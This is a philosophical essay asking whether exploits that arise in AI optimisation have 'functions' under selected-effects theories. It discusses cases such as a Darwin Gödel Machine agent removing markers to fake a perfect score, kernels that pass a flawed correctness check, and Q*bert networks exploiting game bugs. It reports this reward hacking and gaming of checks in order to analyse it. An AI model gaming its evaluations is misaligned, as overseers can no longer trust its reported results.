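The chapter also suggests that processes can be more or less Darwinian, depending on whether variation is undirected, whether small improvements can accumulate, and whether successful variants spread by reproducing. A trait can either have a function or lack one even if its function depends on a process that comes in degrees, though some philosophers see a problem here for selected-effects theories. In the numerical example, selection was only a quarter of the reason for the exploit's spread, but a program still either inherited the exploit because of its effect on reproduction or did not.

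### Breeders and engineers

Suppose a wheat breeder crosses a high-yield variety with a disease-resistant one because she expects some of the offspring to have both traits. She grows the offspring and breeds from the best. Her choice of cross directs the variation, but selection still takes place because she doesn't know which plants will succeed until she grows them.

AlphaEvolve works in a similar way. For one problem, it found much better constructions once Georgiev and colleagues told it that a construction of a certain size was possible. Such hints direct the search much as a breeder's choice of cross does, but they don't remove the need for testing. Runs that used only the most capable language models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheaper ones. Georgiev and colleagues think the cheaper models, whose ideas were generally worse, may have helped by adding variety. That variety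 helps only if the better models can't reliably predict what will succeed.

An engineer who designs a bridge relies more on prediction. She may reject nine designs on paper and build the tenth. Its arches are there because she expected them to carry the load, not because arches had carried it in earlier copies of the bridge. Garson would therefore deny that the bridge gets its function from selected effects. Edmond Goblot, who counted design as a kind of selection, would disagree. On his view, an exploit might have a function as soon as the model proposed it.

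However, the function would then depend on what the model was aiming at, if anything. If it was trying to follow the instructions, removing the markers was supposed to prevent fake records and failed. If it was trying to raise the score, removing them did what it was supposed to do. The edited code is the same in both cases. A function that comes from selection avoids this difficulty because it depends on which programs the system copied and why.

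The two sources of an exploit also call for different remedies. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises AlphaEvolve's users to increase the penalty for breaking a constraint, which changes what selection favours. If that fails, they can change what the model proposes by telling it that solutions which break the constraint are invalid, a remedy that isn't available when changes come from random mutation.

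An instruction alone is weak protection. If it reduces the chance that a new agent contains an exploit to 1 per cent, there is still a 78 per cent chance that at least one agent in a run of 150 will contain it, and a high score then makes that agent more likely to become a parent. Google Cloud also recommends checking the winners on new data after the run, which would catch some exploits whatever their source.

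### Picked once or inherited

An exploit that a model proposes once, in a program that somebody then picks as the final answer, has a much shorter history than one that spreads through several generations. The definitions of function treat the possibilities differently:

| What happens to the exploit | Direct function on Millikan's definition | Function on Garson's theory |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes it, and the program stays in an archive that keeps every working program | no | no |
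| Somebody keeps the program because of its score and discards its rivals | only in later copies | yes |
| The program becomes a parent because of its score, and its children inherit the exploit | yes, in the children | yes |
| The model proposes it separately in several unrelated programs | no | no |

In Garson's theory, outlasting rivals gives a trait a function only if the trait helps its bearer last. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive keeps every agent that runs and can edit code, however badly it scores. Removing the markers therefore did not help agent 114 stay in the archive, although it did make the agent more likely to become a parent.

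The kernel system of Lange and colleagues is harder to classify because a new kernel may have no single parent and the language model does not simply copy earlier ones. The system shows the model up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest, and the model writes a new one. A kernel that passed by exploiting a flaw in the check can therefore serve as an example for later kernels. Millikan's definition can still apply if the new kernel has the exploit because an earlier one had it.

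When a language model proposes the changes, it is difficult to tell whether two programs inherited a shared exploit from a common ancestor or acquired it separately. If two programs share a complicated exploit that arose by random mutation, they probably inherited it, because the same series of accidents is unlikely to happen twice. That inference is much less safe with a language model, because the same model working on the same task may well propose the same exploit again.

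An experiment could separate these possibilities. The model would write many new programs after seeing the earlier ones, and many more after seeing the same earlier programs with the exploit removed. If the exploit appeared in nine out of ten new programs in the first condition but only one out of ten in the second, most of the programs that had it in the first condition would have inherited it. If it appeared in nine out of ten in both conditions, the model would be reinventing it.

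In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for mathematical constructions. Besides passing on code, it gives each new program the best construction found so far as a starting point. If an early program finds a false construction that passes the check, every later program can start from it, even one not descended from the program that found it. The false construction would then give no program an advantage over its rivals, as with the missing answer files in the GenProg experiment.

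### What the recorded ancestry shows

Zhang and colleagues report that agent 114 differs from the first agent by only two changes, the second of which removed the markers. Its parent still had the markers, so agent 114 did not inherit the exploit. The model produced the exploit in a single step, and no earlier success of the exploit helps explain why agent 114 has it.

The same would not be true of agent 114's children, if it had any. The run lasted 150 rounds with one new agent per round, so if the agents' numbers follow the order of their creation, 36 rounds remained after agent 114 was created. If the archive held 100 other agents with an average score of 1, and we ignore the adjustment for existing children, agent 114 would have had about a 2 per cent chance of becoming the parent in each round and roughly an even chance of having at least one child by the end. Zhang and colleagues do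 not discuss any descendants. Sakana AI's "some cases" could refer to relatives of agent 114 or to agents in which the model made a similar change independently.

By both Millikan's definition and Garson's, removing the markers has no direct function in agent 114, as far as its history is known. The researchers also did not adopt the agent as their solution, so the removal did not gain a function that way. The exploit would have had a direct function in a child that inherited it because of agent 114's perfect score.

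The ancestry of the cheating kernels is less clear, because the published accounts describe the exploit and its effect on the results but do not establish whether it passed from one kernel to another. Sakana AI released its best kernels with Lange's original report on the AI CUDA Engineer, along with a dataset of all the kernels the system had discovered. If a cheating kernel is in both collections, the copy among the best kernels is there because of its score, while the copy in the dataset would be there whatever its score. On Millikan's definition, the exploit could have a direct function in the first copy but not in the second, even though the two files are identical.

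## A game-playing network evolved without individual parents

Each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had a parent, even though a language model did the rewriting. An evolution strategy instead makes each new solution by averaging many high-scoring ones, so the result is not a copy of any of them. In 2018 a team at the University of Freiburg used this method to train neural networks to play Atari games, and some networks scored points by exploiting bugs in Q\*bert. If a direct proper function requires copying, it is unclear whether exploiting the bugs could have been one.

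### Luring enemies and blinking platforms

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and the player finishes a level by changing every cube while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) describe two ways their networks got points without playing the game as its designers intended.

One strategy was to lure an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with the player, collect the points for killing it, and repeat. According to the preprint, the player lost a life with each jump but scored enough points to earn it back. In the published version, Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute the trick to a known bug that stops the game from counting the jump as a lost life.

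The other bug was new. When the player finished the first level in a particular order, the game did not move on to the next. The platforms blinked and the score rose quickly while the player hopped about. Lehman and colleagues report that this raised the best score for the game from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, says in BBC News' *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* that it "certainly doesn't look right", but he doubts that the arcade version would do the same. The bug also occurs on the original Atari console, so emulation software did not cause it.

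The team trained networks on each game three times with its main settings. Each final network then played 30 games, with these results for Q\*bert:

| Run | Average score | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 433,050 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 6 |
| Worst | 5,137 | 4,094 |

Only the best run's average is high enough to suggest the blinking bug, so the bug probably appeared in one of the three runs. The network that used it still scored low in 22 of its 30 games. This fits the table, since eight scores of about 970,000 and 22 of about 6,000 would give roughly the best run's average and spread. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not report in how many runs the trick of luring enemies evolved. They also tried other settings, with three runs each, so one in three is only a rough guide to how often the blinking bug evolves.

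### How the strategy forms the next network

Each network turns the latest screen images into a joystick move. Its choice depends on about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. The algorithm starts with one network whose parameters are random, and then repeats these steps:

1. It makes 798 variants of the current network, each by adding a different list of small random changes to the parameters.
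2. Each variant plays one game, and the algorithm ranks the variants by score.
3. It keeps the 50 best variants and discards the rest.
4. It takes a weighted average of the 50, parameter by parameter. This average is the new current network.

The weight of the variant in place i is proportional to ln(50.5) − ln(i). The best variant gets about 8.2 per cent of the total weight and the fiftieth about 0.02 per cent. Only the ranking matters, so a variant that gets a million points from a bug counts for no more than if it had won by one point. (A related strategy developed at OpenAI uses the ranked changes to estimate a gradient.)

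Suppose a network has two parameters, currently 1.0 and 2.0, and the algorithm makes five variants and keeps three. Replacing 50.5 with 3.5 in the formula gives those three weights of about 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08.

| Variant | First parameter | Second parameter | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 90 | 0.64 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 70 | 0.28 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.5 | 40 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.0 | 2.5 | 20 | 0 |
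| E | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 0 |

The parameters of the next network are:

first = 0.64 × 2.0 + 0.28 × 1.5 + 0.08 × 1.0 = 1.78

second = 0.64 × 2.0 + 0.28 × 2.5 + 0.08 × 1.5 = 2.10

No variant had either of these values. The algorithm then discards all five variants, including A.

The Price equation still applies if w stands for a variant's weight instead of its number of copies. The covariance between weight and the first parameter, divided by the average weight, is 0.78, which is how far the parameter moved. There was selection in this statistical sense. But the equation gives the same result whether the winners are copied or averaged, so it can't show that the next network inherited anything in the way Millikan requires.

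### Is an average a copy?

The lecture notes *Meaning naturalised* (2019) list three parts of Millikan's idea of copying: the copy shares properties with the original, a law explains why it does, and the original is a cause of the copy having them. Millikan's 1984 book requires that if the original had been different in the relevant respect, the copy would have been different in the same way. A photocopy passes this test, because a comma added to the original page would also appear on the copy.

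The next network fails this test. If the first parameter of A, the best variant, had been 3.0 instead of 2.0, with the same ranking, the new average would have been 2.42 instead of 1.78, a change of only 0.64. In the Freiburg runs, a change of 1 in the best variant would have changed the average by about 0.08.

Sexual reproduction still involves copying. A child is not a copy of either parent, but its genes are copies of their genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* quotes the biologist George Williams's definition of a gene as "that which separates and recombines with appreciable frequency". If the algorithm recombined A and B, it might produce a network with parameters 2.0 and 2.5, each copied from one parent, whereas averaging leaves no such units intact.

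A closer comparison is blending inheritance, the theory that offspring are a mixture of their parents, which many nineteenth-century biologists accepted. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin used it against Darwin in 1867. If a rare animal with a useful trait mates with ordinary ones, its offspring have half the advantage, its grandchildren a quarter, and its descendants after ten generations about a thousandth. Selection would have little time to act before the advantage disappeared.

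The evolution strategy dilutes a lone winner's changes even more, to 8 per cent in one step. But all 798 variants in the next generation start from the new average, so each receives that 8 per cent. The algorithm also adds new random changes each generation, and variants that happen to have more of the useful change can win again. Useful changes can therefore build up despite the blending, so Jenkin's objection does not rule out adaptation in these networks. It remains open whether their adaptations were copied.

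### Treating the current average as the ancestor

Perhaps the line of descent runs from one average to the next. Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, quotes Millikan as allowing that members of a kind may be copied "from one another or from the same models". Cars from a production line, for example, are copies of a prototype, not of each other. Similarly, the 798 variants are slightly inaccurate copies of the current network.

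The next network, an average of variants, is a closer copy of the current network than a typical variant is. Each variant has 1.7 million random changes, so any two variants differ from the current network in almost unrelated ways, and most of their changes cancel out in the average. If the changes are independent, the next network is only about a fifth as far from the current one as a typical variant is. It is nearly five times as far from the best variant as from the current network. It also passes Millikan's strict test, because adding 1 to a parameter of the current network would add 1 to the same parameter of the next, given the same random changes and ranking.

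The averages were copied but never competed. The team tested each current network only to monitor progress, and the network would have had a successor however badly it played. Millikan (2021) explains in *Biofunctions* that helping a lineage continue cannot be enough for a proper function, because every stage of a cyclical process helps the cycle continue. The trait must also have been selected over actual competitors. The only competitors in the Freiburg experiment were the variants, which were not copied.

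Garson's theory has the same problem. The algorithm discards every variant, even the most successful ones, so none outlasts its rivals. Using a bug could therefore gain a function only if a variant's larger weight in the average counts as reproducing more.

### What the next network would have to inherit

The best solution is probably to ask whether the *behaviour* was copied. For Millikan, a copy is always a copy in some particular respect, and a network can behave as the winners did without sharing any of their parameters. Suppose all 50 winners trigger the blinking bug by visiting the cubes in the same order, and the average uses that order too. If the winners had all used a different order, the average would have used that one. The order then passes the strict test even though the parameters fail it.

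On this view, using the bug has a direct proper function in a network if three things are true:

- Some earlier variants used the bug and ranked higher because of it.
- Their parameters made them more likely to use it than their rivals were.
- Including them in the average made the later network more likely to use it in the same way.

The second condition can fail even if every winner used the bug. Each variant played only one scored game, which began with a random number of idle moves, up to 30. Suppose every variant could trigger the bug from the same 8 starts in 30. About 213 of the 798 would then trigger it, and they would probably fill all 50 winning places. But they would have won because of where they started. Averaging their parameters would not make the next network any better at using the bug. As with the missing answer files in the GenProg experiment, high scores create a function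 only if the trait makes a difference to who wins.

Averaging can also prevent the third condition from being met. Imagine that one parameter decides which way the player goes at the start. Above 2 it goes right, below −2 it goes left, and in between it stands still until an enemy catches it. Both routes lead to the bug. If the three winners have values of 3, −3 and −3, the average is:

0.64 × 3 − 0.28 × 3 − 0.08 × 3 = 0.84

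The next network stands still. All of the winners used the bug, but their average cannot.

The motionless network is better described as never having acquired the function than as malfunctioning. Millikan does allow a malformed item to keep the function of the lineage it was copied from, as a mispronounced word keeps its meaning. But the motionless network is not a poor copy of either route in the way that a mispronounced word is a poor copy of one word. It would be a malfunction if the current networks had gone right for many generations and one bad average had then stopped them from doing so.

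Such failures are less likely when small changes to a network's parameters leave its behaviour intact. Chrabaszcz and colleagues cite a 2017 argument that evolution strategies favour such networks because the strategies improve the performance of many variants of a network, not just one. But a network that tolerates changes to its parameters may not tolerate changes in the game, as the 22 low scores show.

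### Selection without copying

There is a case for assigning functions here even if nothing was copied. With zebras, selection arguably explains only why stripes are common, not why any particular zebra has them. Matthen sets out Sober's reason, which is that a striped animal would have inherited its stripes from its parents whatever happened to the plain ones. (Matthen himself has argued for the opposite answer.)

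In the evolution strategy, selection explains the traits of an individual network. If D had ranked first and A last in the small example, the next network would have had different parameters. Past success therefore explains a single network's traits more directly than it explains a single zebra's stripes. This is a reason to think Millikan's copying requirement is too strict, at least if it applies to parameters and not to behaviour.

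A defender of the requirement can appeal to derived functions instead, as Roloff does for new traits. The Freiburg team wanted networks that scored highly, so a network may have inherited that purpose from the algorithm, however its parameters were calculated. Using the bug would then fulfil the network's derived function, whereas the overflow in Feldt's brake controllers conflicted with their derived function. If the Freiburg team had wanted skilful play, using the bug would have conflicted with the network's derived function too.

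A *direct* function still depends on the history of the run. In the three Q\*bert runs with the main settings, no network averaged more than 8,000 points after what the team calls one hour of training, so the blinking bug seems to have become useful only in the remaining four hours. If many later winners relied on it, the final network probably inherited the behaviour from them. But a network that triggers the bug in only 8 of 30 games might also have acquired the behaviour by chance near the end.

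An experimenter who had saved the random changes could test whether the points from the bug shaped the network by repeating each late update with those points left out of the ranking. If the next network then triggered the bug less often, the original network owed some of its ability to earlier variants' success with the bug. If leaving the points out made no difference in any update, the behaviour would have no direct function, despite a score of nearly a million.

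## From genetic algorithms to gradient descent

The strategy that learned to play Q\*bert averaged its 50 best variants and discarded the other 748. Researchers at OpenAI had already developed a related strategy that also learns from changes that score badly, by moving away from them. When its changes are small, it does almost the same thing as gradient descent, the method that trains most modern neural networks. Gradient descent can produce exploits too, but it involves no reproduction or selection among variants, so it is unclear whether anything it produces has a proper function.

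### Three ways up the same hill

Suppose that a candidate is a single number, x, and that its score is:

f(x) = −(x − 3)²

The best score is 0, at x = 3. Three methods all start at x = 0, where the score is −9.

A tiny genetic algorithm makes two offspring, 0.1 and −0.1. The first scores −8.41 and the second −9.61, so the algorithm keeps 0.1.

An evolution strategy tries the same two numbers but uses them only to estimate how steeply the score rises. The scores differ by 1.2 and the numbers by 0.2, so the estimated slope is 1.2 ÷ 0.2 = 6.

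Gradient descent tries neither number. Calculus gives the slope of this formula at any point as −2(x − 3), which is 6 at x = 0. (Engineers usually have an error to reduce, not a score to raise, hence "descent". Only the sign differs.)

The last two methods then change x by the slope times a small constant, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1/10, both move to 0.6, which neither has scored. With a rate of 1/60, both move to 0.1. All three methods can therefore arrive at the same number, but only the genetic algorithm does so by keeping the best-scoring candidate.

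### How trials turn into a slope

The OpenAI strategy comes from Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. It makes many variants of the current solution by adding σε to it, where σ is the step size and ε is a random number from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then:

estimated slope = average of (score × ε) ÷ σ

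In a network with many parameters, ε is a list with one random number for each parameter, and the result is a list of slopes called the gradient.

The formula works because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. The score of a variant is then roughly the current score plus slope × σε. Multiplying this by ε and dividing by σ gives:

current score × ε ÷ σ + slope × ε²

The average of ε is 0, so the first part averages to 0. The average of ε² is 1, so the second part averages to the slope. Salimans and colleagues test every change together with its opposite, as in the example above, so the first part cancels exactly.

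The estimate is inexact if the slope changes unevenly within a step, but it approaches the true slope as the steps shrink. It was exact for −(x − 3)² because the errors on the two sides cancel. If the score is x³, the true slope at x = 1 is 3. Steps of 1 in both directions give an estimate of 4, steps of 0.1 give 3.01, and steps of 0.01 give 3.0001.

### What disappears along the way

Two methods lie between an ordinary genetic algorithm and gradient descent:

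| Method | Separate lineages | Keeps or copies winners | Scores rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm with a population | yes | yes | yes |
| Mutating one network and keeping the good mutations | no | yes | yes |
| Evolution strategy | no | no | yes |
| Gradient descent | no | no | no |

In a population, two lineages can compete for many generations, as the best cleaner's and the sensor-blocker's did in the cleaning-robot example. With only one network, each mutant either replaces it or disappears.

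An evolution strategy also doesn't use copying. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) calls its variants "pseudo-offspring" because the strategy merges them into a single point instead of letting them reproduce. (This is not the Zhang who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine.) Gradient descent doesn't use variants at all.

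The slope cannot always be computed directly, because that requires a score that changes smoothly with the parameters. A small change to a Q\*bert network may leave every joystick move the same, or it may change one move and lose the game. Salimans and colleagues explain that an evolution strategy avoids this problem by increasing the average score of networks near the current one, which changes smoothly even if the score itself jumps.

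### How similar the methods are in practice

Zhang and colleagues compared an evolution strategy with gradient descent on the standard task of recognising handwritten digits, using a network with 3,274,634 parameters. Because the right answers were known, they could compute the exact gradient at each step and compare it with the strategy's estimate. With 10,000 variants per step, the correlation between the two averaged only 3.9 per cent.

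A rough calculation suggests why the correlation was so low. If the variants come in opposite pairs, they test 5,000 directions out of about 3.3 million. The expected correlation is about the square root of that fraction, √(5,000 ÷ 3,274,634), which is also 3.9 per cent.

Even so, after 2,000 steps the strategy recognised 96.99 per cent of the digits, compared with 98.69 per cent for gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues then added enough random noise to the exact gradient to lower its correlation to the same level. The network trained with this noisy gradient improved at almost exactly the same rate as the one trained by the evolution strategy, down to small fluctuations. With small steps, the strategy therefore behaves like very noisy gradient descent.

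Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that the same is true of mutating a single network. In the strictest version of their method, the program rejects any mutation that increases the error, as about half of all small mutations do. The rest move the network downhill by an average of about 0.8 times the step size, so the average over all attempts is about 0.4 times the step size. As the mutations become very small, the network follows the path of gradient descent plus random noise, which averages out over many runs. In this version the network moves equally fast on steep and gentle slopes, but it matches ordinary gradient descent if the program sometimes accepts a slightly worse mutation. Simulations showed much the same match for mutations that were not vanishingly small.

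Whitelam and colleagues note that this does not hold for more complicated evolutionary methods, such as those that change a network's structure. Where it does hold, nobody could tell from a network's average path whether it had beaten any rivals. If functions depend on history, two networks that took the same path can still differ in their functions.

Evolution strategies also behave less like gradient descent when their steps are large. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) demonstrate this in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, using invented rules for scoring pairs of numbers. Under one rule, the score rises towards a central point but drops to zero in a small hole around it. With a step size of 0.16, the strategy settled in the middle of the hole, because it maximises the average score of the variants around a solution. The solution there scored zero, but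 most of its variants scored well. With a step size of 0.002, the strategy stayed at the edge of the hole, as gradient descent did.

The solution in the hole had no success of its own, so any functions its traits have come from how well its variants did. This is a problem for the view that an evolution strategy gives a solution functions because of that solution's own success.

Large steps also affect the networks that a strategy produces. Lehman and colleagues trained networks to make a simulated humanoid robot walk, using an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and a gradient-based method. They chose ten networks from each method that performed about equally well, then changed their parameters at random. The networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than those from the other two methods.

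### Language models and narrow exploits

For years, researchers used evolution strategies only on networks with up to a few million parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to tune language models with up to eight billion parameters, making only 30 variants per step. The main task was to make a target number from given numbers, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 (100 × (6 + 3) + 50). For a model with three billion parameters, the success rate rose from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, reached at most 32.5 per cent.

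By the rough calculation above, 30 random directions out of three billion should give a correlation of about 0.01 per cent with the true gradient. The strategy still succeeded, which suggests that a great many different changes would have improved the model. Salimans and colleagues had similarly argued that the number of parameters matters less than the difficulty of the problem.

Qiu and colleagues also compared how the two methods affect behaviour by training models to give concise answers. They report that reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless they added a penalty, while the evolution strategy kept producing reasonable behaviour. They think this is mainly because an evolution strategy has to find a whole distribution of good solutions, which is harder to do by exploiting the reward.

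Suppose, for example, that an exploit scores 50, but only when one parameter is within 0.01 of an exact value, and a near miss scores 0. Models in a broad region elsewhere score 5 without using the exploit. With a step size of 0.1, only about 8 per cent of the variants centred on the exploit hit it, so their average score is about 4, and the strategy does better in the broad region. With a step size of 0.01, about 68 per cent hit it, so their average score is about 34, and the strategy does better at the exploit.

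This protects only against exploits that need precise settings. Returning an empty answer might work for a wide range of parameters, and the Q\*bert networks show that averaging variants can lead to an exploit. Qiu and colleagues' evidence on exploits also comes from a single kind of task, so it is too early to say that evolution strategies are generally safer.

### Rivals without copies

Millikan and Neander both require copying for a direct function. An evolution strategy does not copy parameters, so under this requirement it can create a direct function only if it copies behaviour from one network to the next. Gradient descent has no successful variants to copy from.

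Garson's theory also allows functions to come from differential retention, in which some things outlast others without being copied. Garson's main example comes from experiments on kittens in the 1960s. If a kitten has a patch over one eye from birth, then after a few months most neurons in its visual cortex respond only to the other eye, even once the patch is off. Disuse alone doesn't explain this, because in a kitten that cannot see with either eye, the neurons go on responding to both. The connections from a working eye must therefore displace those from a covered one. Garson concludes that the surviving connections have the function of carrying visual information, because that is why they outlasted the others.

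Garson treats learning by trial and error in the same way. An infant might try several cries and keep the piercing one because it brings its father. Millikan regards each later cry as a copy of an earlier one. Garson finds it more natural to say that the infant has kept one habit and dropped others.

However, Garson denies that every useful change in the brain creates a function. According to Hebb's rule, the connection between two neurons grows stronger if one often activates the other. No other connection has to lose, so there is no selection. He thinks the rule can at most amplify functions that already exist.

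Gradient descent resembles Hebb's rule in that no parameter survives at the expense of a rival. It adjusts all the parameters at once. According to Garson's theory, it should therefore create no new functions, at least when it computes the slope from a formula for the error.

But reinforcement learning often combines gradient descent with real competition. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares an evolution strategy with GRPO, a gradient-based method for training language models. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a weight equal to its distance from the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers earn these rewards:

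| Answer | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.67 |
| B | 4 | −0.33 |
| C | 4 | −0.33 |
| D | 2 | −1.00 |

Gradient descent then makes A more likely and the others less likely. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so one answer can become more likely only if others become less likely. Garson's revised theory requires only that the members of a population affect each other's use of a common resource, whether they help or hinder each other. The answers seem to meet this requirement by competing for shares of the total probability. If A earned its reward by exploiting a fault in the scoring, the habit of giving such answers can acquire a function. If all four answers exploited the fault and earned 10, none would be better than average and the exploit would gain no probability, as with the missing answer files in the GenProg experiment.

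On Garson's theory, then, the important difference is between methods that compare scored attempts and methods that compute a slope without scored attempts, rather than between evolution and gradient descent.

His theory is harder to apply to evolution strategies, which discard every variant. Perhaps the current network is like the infant and its variants are like the infant's trial cries. Only habits that worked for the variants would then persist in the network.

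Even so, the result may depend on whether the average score is subtracted. In the basic formula, each variant contributes according to its own score, so none takes influence away from another. Qiu and colleagues first subtract the average score, so a variant counts in favour of its changes only if it beats the average. The variants now compete, but the subtraction mainly reduces noise and hardly alters the slope that the strategy finds on average, so it would be odd if it created functions that were not there before.

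### Learning from feedback

If a function requires selection, then much of what people learn may have no function either. In *Learning and selection*, Kingsbury (2008) compares learning with a general account of selection that covers evolution, the immune system and behaviour, and finds that some kinds of learning fit it but many do not. For instance, a child who learns to tie a knot by watching a parent may get it right the first time, without trying and rejecting other ways.

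The philosopher David Papineau suggested that the beliefs people learn have proper functions because learning selects them, much as evolution selects instincts. Kingsbury considers two ways of developing this suggestion and rejects both.

One response is to accept that many learned things have no direct functions. Another is to argue that learning can create functions without being a kind of selection. The philosopher Nicholas Shea takes the second approach, and *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) extends it to neural networks. On Shea's view, natural selection and learning from feedback are two different ways something can persist because of its effects, and in both cases producing those effects becomes its function. Shea counts learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that reliably bring about particular results.

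Butlin's example is AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. AlexNet is trained by showing it a picture, comparing its answer with the correct label, and using gradient descent to adjust its parameters. Combinations that give the right answer tend to persist, while those that give the wrong answer change. Butlin holds that the parts of the network that persist for this reason have functions.

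This would apply to exploits too. Suppose every photograph of a panda in the training set has a photo agency's stamp in the corner, and the network learns to detect the stamp. The stamp detector persists because it produces the answer "panda" when that answer is correct. It therefore has a function on Butlin's view, although it will be useless for recognizing pandas in photographs without the stamp.

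#### Expected success and real success

One might object that gradient descent strengthens the stamp detector because it has calculated that doing so would reduce the error, not because a stronger detector has already reduced it. Garson makes a similar point about the first corkscrew.

The objection is right about each single change but leaves out what happens next. The system runs the changed network, compares its answers with the labels again, and makes another change if they are still wrong. In the one-number example, x stops at 3 because the slope there is 0. It stays there because of the score it gets, and it would move on if it scored best somewhere else. So its actual performance helps explain why it persists, even though the method never tried 2.9 or 3.1 for comparison.

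The rivals in this explanation are merely possible. On Griffiths's account, merely possible rivals can maintain a function after mutation stops. Letting them create a function goes further, and Millikan rules this out by requiring actual competitors.

#### The leaking hose

Butlin acknowledges that something can persist because of an effect without having that effect as its function. In a well-known counterexample to Wright's definition, Christopher Boorse imagines a leak in a gas hose. The leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function.

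Shea avoids this result by allowing only certain processes to create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. A critic could object that this is a list rather than an explanation. Butlin defends the list by arguing that both processes can gradually build up complex adaptations, which a leak cannot do. He adds that any real learning process itself has a function, which comes from evolution or a designer.

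The last reason resembles Millikan's account of derived functions, and the two can lead to different conclusions about exploits. AlexNet's designers wanted it to recognise what is in a picture. If the stamp detector gets its function from the purpose of the training, it is meant to recognise pandas and does so badly, but if it gets its function from the feedback, it is meant to produce the label that the training data rewarded and does so well. Shea and Butlin need the function to come from the feedback if functions are to depend on the effects that actually made something persist.

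### Functions without goals

A heart has a function but no goals, and Butlin thinks the same is true of AlexNet. He argues that a system has goals only if its learning process is sensitive to "instrumental value", meaning that it can favour an output because of what the output makes possible later. AlexNet's answer about one picture does not affect which picture comes next, so the network cannot learn to give an answer for the sake of a later reward.

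Butlin's contrasting example is DQN, another network that learned to play Atari games. It estimates the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of the best next action, slightly reduced because it comes later. Suppose one move earns a point but leads to no more, while another earns nothing but leads to a position worth ten points. If DQN multiplies later rewards by 0.9, its estimate for the second move will rise towards 9, and it will learn to give up the immediate point. Butlin says that DQN has goals, though he does not mean that it has them in mind as a person does.

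The condition excludes some systems that learn from rewards. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best has no goals, because its choices do not change what it faces next. A language model that has only learned to predict the next word also has no goals, because its predictions during training do not affect the text it sees. A network trained in the right way still has goals after it stops learning, because its past learning explains what it does.

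Butlin also considers a network that learns from recorded examples to make the same moves as a system like DQN. He denies that this imitator has goals, because its own training did not depend on what the moves led to. On Millikan's definition, however, the imitator might have direct functions. Suppose the original system learned to exploit a bug because doing so earned points, and the imitator learned the same moves from it. If the original had used different moves, the imitator would have too, so its moves are arguably copies of successful ones. It could then have the function of exploiting the bug without having the goal of scoring points.

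The Q\*bert networks are a harder case for Butlin. Their moves affected what they saw next, and completing the level in the order that triggered the bug raised the score only later. But the evolution strategy used only the ranking of final scores. Butlin says that goals arise when a system stores information about how its inputs relate to later feedback. He accepts the Monte Carlo control method, which records the total reward that follows each action but not where each action leads. An evolution strategy is cruder because it does not record individual actions. Yet the later effects of actions influence what it learns in broadly the same way, through the total, so Butlin should probably accept that these networks had goals.

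### Does a smooth series rule out a boundary?

One could argue that since a genetic algorithm can create functions, gradient descent must create them too. Each method in the series from one to the other differs only slightly from the one before, so it would be arbitrary to say that functions stop at any particular point. A sceptic could run the same argument backwards and conclude that even a genetic algorithm creates no functions.

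Neither version works, because a series can approach a limit that lacks a property every member has. Regular polygons with more and more sides approach a circle, which has no corners, even though every polygon does. Similarly, an evolution strategy scores variants however small its steps are, whereas gradient descent scores none. The results become more alike, but selected-effects theorists have never held that two things with the same features must have the same functions. That view would require them to give a function to the heart of a living person's accidental double.

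Other parts of the series are gradual. An averaging strategy that gives the best variant all of the weight copies it exactly. The Freiburg strategy gave the best variant 8 per cent, and there is no obvious point between the two at which copying stops. But many real distinctions have vague boundaries. Garson says that his own requirement of a population is vague in the ordinary way that "bald" is, and that this does not make functions depend on anyone's interests.

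In his earlier paper, Garson suggested measuring how closely a group is connected by the share of possible pairs whose members affect each other's chances. Ten individuals form 45 pairs, so if the members of 18 pairs affect each other's chances, the measure is 0.4. One could then set a threshold, which he admits would be somewhat arbitrary, or say that some groups are more like populations than others and that functions therefore come in degrees. Copying could also be a matter of degree, which would make it unclear whether some averaged networks have functions but would not affect the clear cases.

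A stronger argument for including gradient descent starts from Garson's reason for dropping the copying requirement, which is that the theory explains just as much without it. Shea and Butlin can argue that the theory also explains just as much without requiring rivals. The stamp detector's effect on the error helps explain why the detector is there. A parameter that makes no difference to the error keeps its random starting value, so the theory can still separate functions from accidents. If somebody later damages the detector, it will fail to do what made it persist.

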